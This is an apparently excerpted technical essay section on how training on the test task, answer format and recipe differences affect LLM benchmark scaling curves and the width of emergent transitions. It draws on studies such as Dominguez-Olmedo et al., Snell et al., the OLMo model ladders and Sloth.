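Replacing raw compute with balanced compute or measured loss moves a model along the horizontal axis without changing its score. Another approach keeps raw compute on the axis and gives all the models the same extra training before the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses this approach to estimate how much of the difference between families comes from training on the test task. The paper defines this as training on data that resembles a benchmark's task or format but does not include the test questions.

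"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" doesn't treat training on the test task as cheating. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by benchmark performance, which can have the same effect less directly. If such choices raise scores at a given level of compute, they look like efficiency offsets on a plot against raw compute.

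### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known token counts. They then fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. The threshold c is the log compute at which scores leave chance, and α is the gain per unit of log compute after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. They chose November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention these practices around then. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the conclusions.

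The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.

In this formula, θ raises the line, which on the sloping part is the same as shifting it left by θ/α. The LLaMA models gain about 25 MMLU points per OOM, so a lead of 7.3 points corresponds to an efficiency offset of roughly 0.3 OOMs. On average, a newer model needs about half as much compute as an older one to reach the same MMLU score.

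The effect of this offset on a pooled width depends on where the newer models sit on the compute axis. Their average log₁₀ compute, calculated from the listed sizes and token counts, is 22.96, against 22.53 for the older models. Most of that difference comes from the eight Pythia models, six of which used less than 10²² FLOP. Without Pythia, the older average is 22.89. Being newer therefore has little to do with compute in this collection, and the offset acts mainly as scatter. An offset of 0.3 OOMs for 20 of the 56 models has a standard deviation of 0.14 OOMs, which would widen a 2.7-OOM transition by only about 0.02 OOMs. However, individual families can differ by much more than this average, and a constant offset poorly describes the effect of training on the test task.

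### Fine-tuning every model on the same data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on a specific kind of data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens). Each model went through its data three times. Even three passes through the mathematics data add only 0.2% to the 300 billion tokens that each Pythia model had already seen, so fine-tuning barely moves the models along the compute axis.

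After training on the test task was equalised, newer and older models followed nearly the same trend. The newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 7.3 points to −0.5. Older models gained the most, and many rose from chance to well above it. Newer models gained little, as expected if their developers had already trained them on similar material.

The result is more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a second regression, with fixed bends at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the remaining difference on MMLU is −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K, the difference is 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so a lead of 6 points, a third of the original gap, is still compatible with the data.

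Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models. They tried five learning rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. The newer models went only from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead. The researchers also compared models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed that lead too.

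### Making the gap appear and disappear

If training on the test task explains the newer models' lead, giving older models that training should produce the same lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took each older model trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute of the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned a copy for one pass over the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than newer models lead older ones. When they then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the difference disappeared.

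They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were trained on 64,000 task examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks.

Another check changes the format of the questions rather than the models. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees only the question and the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. In MMLU's format, the model sees all the answers and has to choose a letter. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag in the cloze format, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.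 Switching MMLU to the cloze format eliminated their lead on that benchmark.

This is good evidence against leaked test questions as the main cause, because a model that had memorised the answers should do well in either format. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, scores in the cloze format rise without an obvious threshold, while scores with lettered answers stay near chance until somewhere between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and then climb sharply. The questions, models and compute figures are the same in both formats, so the answer format is part of the reason the measured transition is narrow.

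Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise with lettered answers when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for the probability a model puts on the right answer.

### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families in the collection probably differ a lot in how much they were trained on the test task. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which probably contains little that resembles a benchmark. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining mixture included instruction data.

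| Family | Sizes compared | Training compute (FLOP) | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² | At chance at every size |
| Llama 2 | 7B to 70B | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ | Below Qwen 1.5 at similar compute |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5B to 14B | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 3.4 × 10²³ | Best for its compute |

After fine-tuning, all three follow similar trends on MMLU and GSM8K. This helps in fitting a width mainly because Pythia's eight sizes, which span more than two orders of magnitude, no longer all score at chance, so they add evidence about the slope within a single family.

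The largest Pythia model and the smallest Llama 2 model are 0.6 orders of magnitude apart in compute, so these two families can't be compared at equal compute. Only Qwen 1.5 overlaps with both.

### A rise that starts earlier

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and refitted the threshold each time. At the start, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. The threshold thus fell by 1.2 orders of magnitude. The R² of a straight line on log compute (the share of the variation in scores that the line explains) rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

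In one version of their abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that emergence largely vanishes after the adjustment. They revised this to say that it disappears gradually as models train on the test task, which better describes a threshold that keeps moving to lower compute.

The paper fits thresholds and straight lines, not sigmoids, so it reports no 10%-to-90% widths. A rough calculation suggests that the transition gets wider after fine-tuning. LLaMA 65B, trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, scores 63.9% on MMLU. A straight line from chance at 10²² FLOP to that score rises 22 points per OOM, so it takes 2.7 OOMs to cover the 60 points between 10% and 90% of the range from chance to a perfect score. If the line starts at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and LLaMA 65B's score stays the same, it rises only 13 points per OOM and takes 4.6 OOMs. If fine-tuning lifts LLaMA 65B to 70%, the width is still about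 3.9 OOMs. The slope would stay at 22 points per OOM only if fine-tuning raised that model's score to 91%, which is hard to believe.

The increase in R² from 0.63 to 0.95 is larger than the fall in scatter alone would produce. A straight line fits badly when scores are flat and then rise, even if every model lies exactly on that curve, so part of the increase comes from the bend moving out of the fitted range. The fits with a threshold and a new-versus-old term already had an R² above 0.9 before any fine-tuning.

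The slope of the straight line is still much better determined afterwards. With n models, its relative standard error is

√((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2)))

For 36 older models, the relative standard error of the slope is 13% at an R² of 0.63 and 4% at 0.95, and a width calculated from the slope has about the same relative error. Both percentages are too low, because models from one family aren't independent. Even so, equalising the training probably makes the measured transition wider and its width easier to estimate.

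Fine-tuning changes the shape of the curve as well as its position, and a simple example shows why. Suppose that the score above chance, as a fraction of its maximum, is the share of answers a model knows multiplied by the share of those it can express in the required format. A small model that knows 20% of the answers but can express only a tenth of them scores 26.5% on a four-choice test. If fine-tuning fixes the format problem, it scores 40%. A large model that knows 70% and can already express 95% of them goes from 75% to 77.5%. Measured in OOMs, the gain is large near the threshold before fine-tuning and small near the top of the curve. A single δ therefore can't describe a family trained on the test task, and a shared-slope fit would treat the change in shape as a change in position.

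### The same shift within one family

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a similar shift without mixing recipes. They worked with OpenLLaMA V1, an open reproduction of LLaMA, and used checkpoints from the training runs of its 3B, 7B and 13B sizes. Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss, which is comparable across these models because they share their data and tokenizer. They fitted

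score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the loss, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, A is the slope and B is the floor. Fine-tuning on a task moved E towards weaker models, by the same amount for all three sizes. More fine-tuning data moved it further, following

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + F

where D is now the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and F are fitted constants. (On MMLU, which has no proper training set, they fine-tuned on the test questions and evaluated on the separate validation questions.)

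Snell and colleagues wanted to predict when larger models would start to succeed without any fine-tuning. They fitted the curve to fine-tuned 3B checkpoints, extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and compared the prediction with the 7B and 13B models. On four benchmarks the predicted threshold was off by 0.003 to 0.064 in loss. The predictions are less precise than they sound, because for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the MMLU error of 0.041 is equivalent to about 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of two, under the original Chinchilla formula. They could predict successfully about 4 times ahead in compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about 2 times ahead on the other two benchmarks.

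OpenLLaMA also shows that one family's threshold can be far from the pooled threshold. The first V1 checkpoint past the MMLU threshold had used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times the compute at which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place the threshold for older models as a group. Part of that difference may arise because the OpenLLaMA checkpoints come from unfinished training runs.

Snell and colleagues' formula suggests the opposite about the length of the transition. It has the same slope A for every amount of fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning shifts the curve along the loss axis without stretching it. An equal step in loss takes less compute when the loss is higher. By the original Chinchilla formula, cutting the reducible loss from 0.3 to 0.2 takes 1.1 OOMs of balanced compute, while cutting it from 0.4 to 0.3 takes 0.8. A transition that moved from the lower range to the higher one would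 therefore span fewer OOMs of compute.

I put less weight on this than on the calculation from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' thresholds. Snell and colleagues chose their formula to locate the start of the rise, and say they weren't trying to extrapolate accurately beyond it. The shared slope is also an assumption in the fit.

Snell and colleagues also compared OpenLLaMA V1 with V2, which was trained on different data. V2 starts to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.32 on a common web dataset, and V1 only at 2.23, so V2 seems to need less general language ability before it improves. They saw no sign that V2 then improves more slowly, either on MMLU or on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. However, V2 also has a different tokenizer. If these losses are per token, the whole difference could be explained by V2's tokens holding 4% more text than V1's.

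### A confounder or a gain in efficiency?

Fine-tuning could bring out an ability the model already had or speed up the learning of a new one, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know which. The answer partly determines whether fine-tuning corrects a bias or erases a real advantage. They found that giving no worked examples instead of five left the MMLU threshold almost unchanged, while a very restricted update to the model's weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. The second result is consistent with the ability already being there, but doesn't prove it.

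For MMLU, the effect of changing the format is fairly strong evidence of a confounder. Newer models have no significant lead when they don't have to pick a letter, so they probably don't know much more than older models with the same compute. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because two hundred million tokens of worked mathematics may well teach a model some mathematics. If a developer had included them in pretraining, the model would be better at such problems, and there would be no reason to call that an artefact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that the benefit of task data saturates and that their fine-tuning reaches that point. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence for this, but that doesn't show whether the newer models' advantage was familiarity with the task or skill at mathematics.

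They repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks without choosing new fine-tuning data. The table gives the newer models' lead at equal compute as a share of the difference between the best and worst models.

| Benchmark | Lead before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | No significant lead |
| MMLU | 15.3% | No significant lead |
| GPQA | 14.5% | No significant lead |
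| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | 19% smaller, still significant |
| MUSR | 12.1% | No significant lead |
| MATH Level 5 | 10.0% | 33% smaller, still significant |
| BBH | 9.7% | 40% smaller, no longer significant |

The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Most of the multiple-choice examples had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut its questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. But a real improvement in mathematics would also leave a gap on MATH Level 5, the benchmark on which Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that the boundary of attainable scores moved.

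Equal scores at equal raw compute can also hide progress. Many newer developers train small models on far more than the balanced amount of text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B with similar raw compute, even though its predicted loss is worse. Under the Chinchilla formulas, Llama 2 70B has between 2 times (original coefficients) and 6 times (replication) the balanced compute of Llama 3 8B. If those formulas can be trusted at Llama 3 8B's nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, something in Llama 3's recipe made up a deficit of 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data and plotting scores against raw compute would hide that gain.

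Experiments with training data suggest that the gains are partly general and partly specific to the tests. In the Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting documents that resemble ten benchmarks cut the compute needed on those benchmarks by an average factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text, or 0.67 OOMs. At the largest scale tested, a model trained on these documents scored 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, against 64.8% for one trained on text from a standard quality filter. But it scored lower on 39 other benchmarks, at 44.2% against 46.3%. In models of the same size trained on a tenth as much text, selecting documents that resemble those 39 benchmarks raised the average on the original ten from 56.0% with unfiltered text to 60.9%. That looks like a real gain in efficiency, though the two sets of benchmarks have some formats in common.

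Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues build their method on this difference. In a follow-up on a wider set of tasks, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed about which models are better. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs.

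A single number per model can capture 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. Within the Qwen family, the share rises from 74% to 93%. After fine-tuning, the per-model number increases with training compute across Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Using one efficiency offset per family for many benchmarks is therefore a more reasonable approximation for equally prepared models than for models as released.

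Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created the new order. For base models, the error in predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning already predicted the later benchmark rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Rankings don't measure how far apart models are, so better agreement between them doesn't establish how wide a transition is.

The adjustment also doesn't suit every purpose. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt distinguish a model's potential after adaptation from its performance as released, and the width of a transition likewise depends on which of the two is measured. Someone deciding which base model to adapt wants the curve after fine-tuning, but predicting when an unmodified model will pass a test requires the original curve, including its steep threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters,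 and some companies make it hard to fine-tune their models, so an analyst often can't adjust the points at the far right of a plot.

Leaderboards also give developers a reason to keep training on the test task. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test gives a single equilibrium that ranks models by their underlying quality. If the developers with the largest budgets also put the most effort into test preparation, a pooled fit to unadjusted scores would make the transition look too narrow.

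### Reasoning models

The adjustment is harder to apply to models that write out long chains of reasoning, because the result depends on which training examples are chosen. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the training dataset.

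Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer, which they first use to teach the format through reinforcement learning. Then the model answers each benchmark question 32 times, and they reward the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. The method trains on the benchmark's questions but never uses the benchmark's answers. As a check, they trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were almost the same.

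Published mathematics scores put fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of 27 points above the base model. After Wang and Heckel's adjustment, the gap nearly vanished. A smaller comparison with Llama 3.2 3B gave a similar result:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, adjusted | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
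| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

A curve through these two models' published MATH500 scores would rise by 49 points with hardly any extra compute. After the adjustment, it would rise by only 6 points.

Qwen may be an unusually favourable case. *Mirage or Method* (2025) measures how often models can already solve a task within several attempts, and finds that Qwen2.5 starts out strong on mathematics and Llama 3.1 weak. It argues that conclusions about reinforcement learning depend on this starting point. Wang and Heckel's Llama result makes it less likely that their finding is peculiar to Qwen, but that result comes from a single pair of 3-billion-parameter models.

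One Qwen model was also an exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model, kept its advantage after the adjustment. Its real advantage may be even larger, because Wang and Heckel cut answers off at 3,072 tokens and such models often reason for longer. Familiarity with the test can't easily explain this lead. Some of it probably reflects the compute that DeepSeek spent on the stronger model. A 6ND axis doesn't count that compute, and fine-tuning on the test task can't correct for the omission.

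## Fits within one family and fits that share a slope

Fine-tuning every model on the same data removes one difference between training recipes, but this correction isn't needed if all the models in a fit already follow the same recipe. Published families usually have too few informative sizes for a good fit, so some researchers train their own suite of small models.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a "ladder" of models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. These 16 models share their architecture and data mix with two much larger target models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.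 Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets together.

The prediction has two steps. The first predicts a loss from the number of parameters N and tokens D, using the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, in bits per byte, and each benchmark has its own five constants. The second step converts this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid whose floor and ceiling are also fitted. This second fit uses about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder's training runs and one artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy. The artificial point keeps the curve reasonable when the small models are too weak to show where it levels off.

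All the benchmarks use the cloze format, without lettered answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
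| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The first four predictions are within about 2 points, but both ARC predictions are 8 to 11 points too low. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. They were also larger with a smaller ladder: when the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

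Sharing a dataset and an architecture doesn't put all the models on one curve against raw compute. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced N and D in the first step with compute alone, the error in the 13B model's predicted MMLU loss rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, because the models differ so much in tokens per parameter. (On the two ARC benchmarks the simpler formula did better.)

### The width for a single recipe

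Bhagia and colleagues don't report transition widths, but their fitted constants give a rough estimate. For HellaSwag, the accuracy curve runs from 26% to 99%, with its midpoint at a loss of 0.77 and a slope of 12.74. It completes 10% and 90% of its rise at losses of 0.77 ± (ln 9)/12.74, or 0.94 and 0.60. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching the first loss takes about 190 million parameters and 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and reaching the second takes about 166 billion parameters and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The width is therefore about 5.9 OOMs, give or take a few tenths because the published constants are rounded. The parameter counts leave out embeddings, which slightly stretches the low end of the axis.

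Even with the data and architecture fixed, the width depends on how the developer scales up:

| How the developer scales up | Start of the rise (FLOP) | End of the rise (FLOP) | HellaSwag width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 |
| 4 trillion tokens at every size | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |

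Giving a tiny model 4 trillion tokens wastes compute, so the rise starts much further right while its end hardly moves. This last row extrapolates the formula far beyond the ladder's range, since the smallest model in the row would have only 15 million parameters. But the direction of the effect is clear, and the effect applies to families like Pythia that use the same number of tokens at every size.

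The ladder covers only part of the HellaSwag transition. Its smallest model is near the 10% point, and its best model scores a little over 60%, which is about the midpoint. The 13B target reaches 78% of the range. The curve above that is extrapolated, and the artificial point largely determines its ceiling.

Coverage is much worse on MMLU, where the best ladder model scores about 36% and the 13B target 51.6%. Even with the targets included, the data cover only about the lowest third of the range. The fitted loss can't fall below 0.45, which corresponds to 77% accuracy, so the curve never reaches its 90% point and has no 10%-to-90% width on a compute axis. A plain sigmoid from chance to 100%, passing through the best ladder model and the 13B target, would be about 8.5 OOMs wide, compared with the 2.7 OOMs estimated earlier from two LLaMA models. Most of that difference probably comes from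 the answer format, since the LLaMA scores are for lettered answers.

Bhagia and colleagues also tested lettered answers, using checkpoints of the two target models because every ladder model scored at chance. Scores stayed at chance, then rose rapidly, then grew slowly and steadily. For each model, the rapid rise came at the same training step on every benchmark, around 70,000 for the 7B and 20,000 for the 13B. Given the batch sizes, those steps correspond to 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. These are nearly equal, and close to the 10²² FLOP at which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place the MMLU threshold for older models. The curve isn't a sigmoid, so a single width would describe neither the rapid rise nor the slow growth after it.

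A modest error in predicted accuracy can cause a large error in the width of a transition. On ARC-Challenge, the best ladder model scores about 40%. A sigmoid that rises from chance to 100% and passes through that score and the 7B model's predicted score of 51.5% is 10.8 OOMs wide. With the 7B model's actual score of 61.9%, the width is 6.2 OOMs. A prediction error of about 10 points, which a forecaster might tolerate, therefore changes the increase in compute needed for the transition by a factor of about 40,000.

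### Small families and borrowed parameters

Most families have far fewer models than the ladder. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected losses for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. In each test they left out a family's largest model and predicted its loss from the smaller ones.

They conclude that an error of about 4% is usually the best one can expect, partly because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up with losses almost that far apart. Near Chinchilla's loss, the original Chinchilla formula makes a 4% difference in loss equivalent to about 0.8 OOMs of compute, a factor of six. Most pairs of runs should agree better than that, but a fit to three or four models can't average out even one bad run. In small families, using more compute for the training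 models didn't reliably reduce the error.

Including checkpoints from the middle of training made the fits much better, as long as the first 10% or so of each run was left out. Training several small models was also sometimes better than training one large one, because it averages out random variation between runs. To measure the width of a transition, though, the small models still have to score above chance.

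Choshen and colleagues also took the constants for model size from an earlier study of a different family and fitted only the remaining constants to the new family. For OLMo, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%, using only checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. But for OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when the largest smaller model had 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% when it had 30 billion. By comparison, assuming that the target does no better than the best smaller model gave an average error of about 18% across families.

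The fitted constants differ widely between families, even where borrowed constants predict well. Several combinations of constants can give almost the same losses over the relevant range, so a good forecast from borrowed constants doesn't show that two families have the same slope. These results are also for loss, and a benchmark's sigmoid adds its own uncertainty.

### Recipe changes that move the ceiling

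A shared slope with a free midpoint assumes that changing the recipe only slides the curve sideways. Reinforcement learning provides a controlled test of which changes do this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and changed one part of the reinforcement-learning recipe at a time. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted

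R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, M the midpoint and B the steepness. This is a sigmoid in log compute. In the notation used so far, β = B × ln 10, so the width is 1.91/B OOMs.

The horizontal axis is GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, not pretraining compute, and each curve follows one model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. The widths therefore can't go into a table with those for MMLU or HellaSwag. The evidence that recipe changes can affect a sigmoid in different ways is still relevant.

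Some changes raised the ceiling, A. Computing the model's final output layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing one common loss function with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. PipelineRL, a setup in which the machines that generate answers keep working while others update the model, increased B and left A about the same. Loss averaging, normalisation and the order of the training problems also mainly affected efficiency.

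PipelineRL saves time by keeping machines from sitting idle. A constant percentage saving should move only the midpoint, M, and leave B unchanged. Since the fitted B did change, either the saving grew during training or the fit attributed part of a shift in M to B, which can easily happen when the data cover only part of the curve. Some of the gain would disappear if the axis counted operations instead of hours.

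The change in ceiling is a bigger problem for a shared-slope fit, because no single offset can describe it. If the pass rate starts at zero, B is 1, and the precision fix changes only A, the efficiency offset grows from 0.15 OOMs at a pass rate of 0.30 to 0.74 at 0.50. In a fit that forces both recipes to have the same ceiling, this growth would wrongly appear as a difference in slope.

Khatri and colleagues also found methods that looked better on a small budget and worse when extrapolated to a large one. An offset measured on small models could therefore have the wrong sign for large ones.

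### Sloth

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to share slopes across pretrained families. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning or following instructions, determine a model's scores on all benchmarks.

First, each skill depends on parameters and tokens:

θₖ = aₖ + uₖ log N + vₖ log D + wₖ log N log D

The intercept aₖ differs between families and absorbs whatever N and D don't explain, such as data quality. The slopes uₖ, vₖ and wₖ are the same for every family.

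Second, each benchmark combines the skills with its own weights λₖ and constant b:

y = b + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

Third, a rising curve converts y into a score between chance and 100%. The basic version uses the standard sigmoid. The full version uses a small neural network whose output can only rise with y. This curve has no single slope to convert into a width, so an analyst would have to read the 10% and 90% points off it.

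The family intercept does the same job as the efficiency offset δ. If skills depended only on log compute, with slopes βₖ, then a family's offset on a benchmark would be

δ = (λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …) / (λ₁β₁ + λ₂β₂ + …)

With a single skill, the weights cancel and δ = a/β on every benchmark. With two or more, a family can be efficient at mathematics but inefficient at following instructions. The results support using more than one skill. On IFEval, adding a second skill reduces the average error of the full version of *Sloth* from 9.9 percentage points to 4.9.

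Sharing skills between benchmarks also reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, *Sloth* has 159 parameters, while a separate compute curve for each benchmark, with an intercept for every family, requires 396.

Because one term contains both log N and log D, families with "shared slopes" can still have different widths. The effect of model size on a skill is uₖ + wₖ log D, so it can be larger in families with more training text. Maia Polo and colleagues justify this term with plots in which scores hardly rise with size for Pythia but rise steeply for Qwen2, which was trained on far more text. The plots show MMLU-Pro and BBH scores, and part of the contrast may arise because a family scoring near chance looks flat whatever its true slope.

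Estimating the effect of tokens is harder still. Many families train every size on the same number of tokens, so log D is constant within the family and its direct effect, vₖ log D, can't be separated from the intercept. Only families that train different sizes on different numbers of tokens provide evidence about vₖ. This may help explain an odd result from Maia Polo and colleagues, who calculate that the way to get the most reasoning skill from 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is to train 31 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, fewer than 6 tokens per parameter. With a poorly estimated vₖ, the fit may give a good width for a developer who scales size at a fixed number of tokens, but a poor one for a developer who scales both size and tokens.

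### One intercept or many

Maia Polo and colleagues compared *Sloth* with simpler fits on 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their data cover 30 families, or 53 if instruction-tuned versions are counted separately. In each test, they trained the fit on the smallest model of one family and on the other families, then predicted the scores of that family's larger models. If the test family was a base family, they removed its instruction-tuned relatives from the training data, and vice versa.

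The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The first leaderboard has six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the second has six harder ones, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The last column is for a single fit to families that appear on both.

| Fit | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard | All 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, one intercept for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
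| Compute, family intercepts, shared slope | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Parameters and tokens, family intercepts, no shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Full *Sloth*, best number of skills | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Giving each family its own intercept accounts for most of the improvement. On the first leaderboard it cuts the error by 2.9 points, and the rest of *Sloth* cuts it by only 0.8 more. The last row also somewhat understates the error, because it uses the number of skills that gave the lowest error on the test families. On the second leaderboard, other numbers of skills give errors of 3.3 to 4.1.

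Family intercepts help some families and hurt others. On the first leaderboard, they cut the error for Llama 3 from 10.5 to 2.9 points and for StarCoder2, a family of coding models, from 13.8 to 3.2. But they raised it for Pythia from 2.6 to 5.1 and for EleutherAI's older GPT-Neo and GPT-J models from 2.4 to 7.8. Overall, they lowered the error for 11 of the 19 test families, raised it for 7 and left 1 unchanged. They probably hurt these older families because the fit includes only one model from each, and that model is tiny. Pythia's smallest model has 70 million parameters and is at chance on most tests, so its score contains almost no information about the family's offset, and the noise in that score carries over to the predictions for the larger models.

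Maia Polo and colleagues also tried *Sloth* with one set of intercepts shared by all families. On some benchmarks, its errors were nearly as low as those of the version with separate intercepts for each family. These errors were measured with the model fit jointly to all 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Compute, one intercept | *Sloth*, one set of intercepts | *Sloth*, family intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
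| GPQA | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HellaSwag | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| BBH | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
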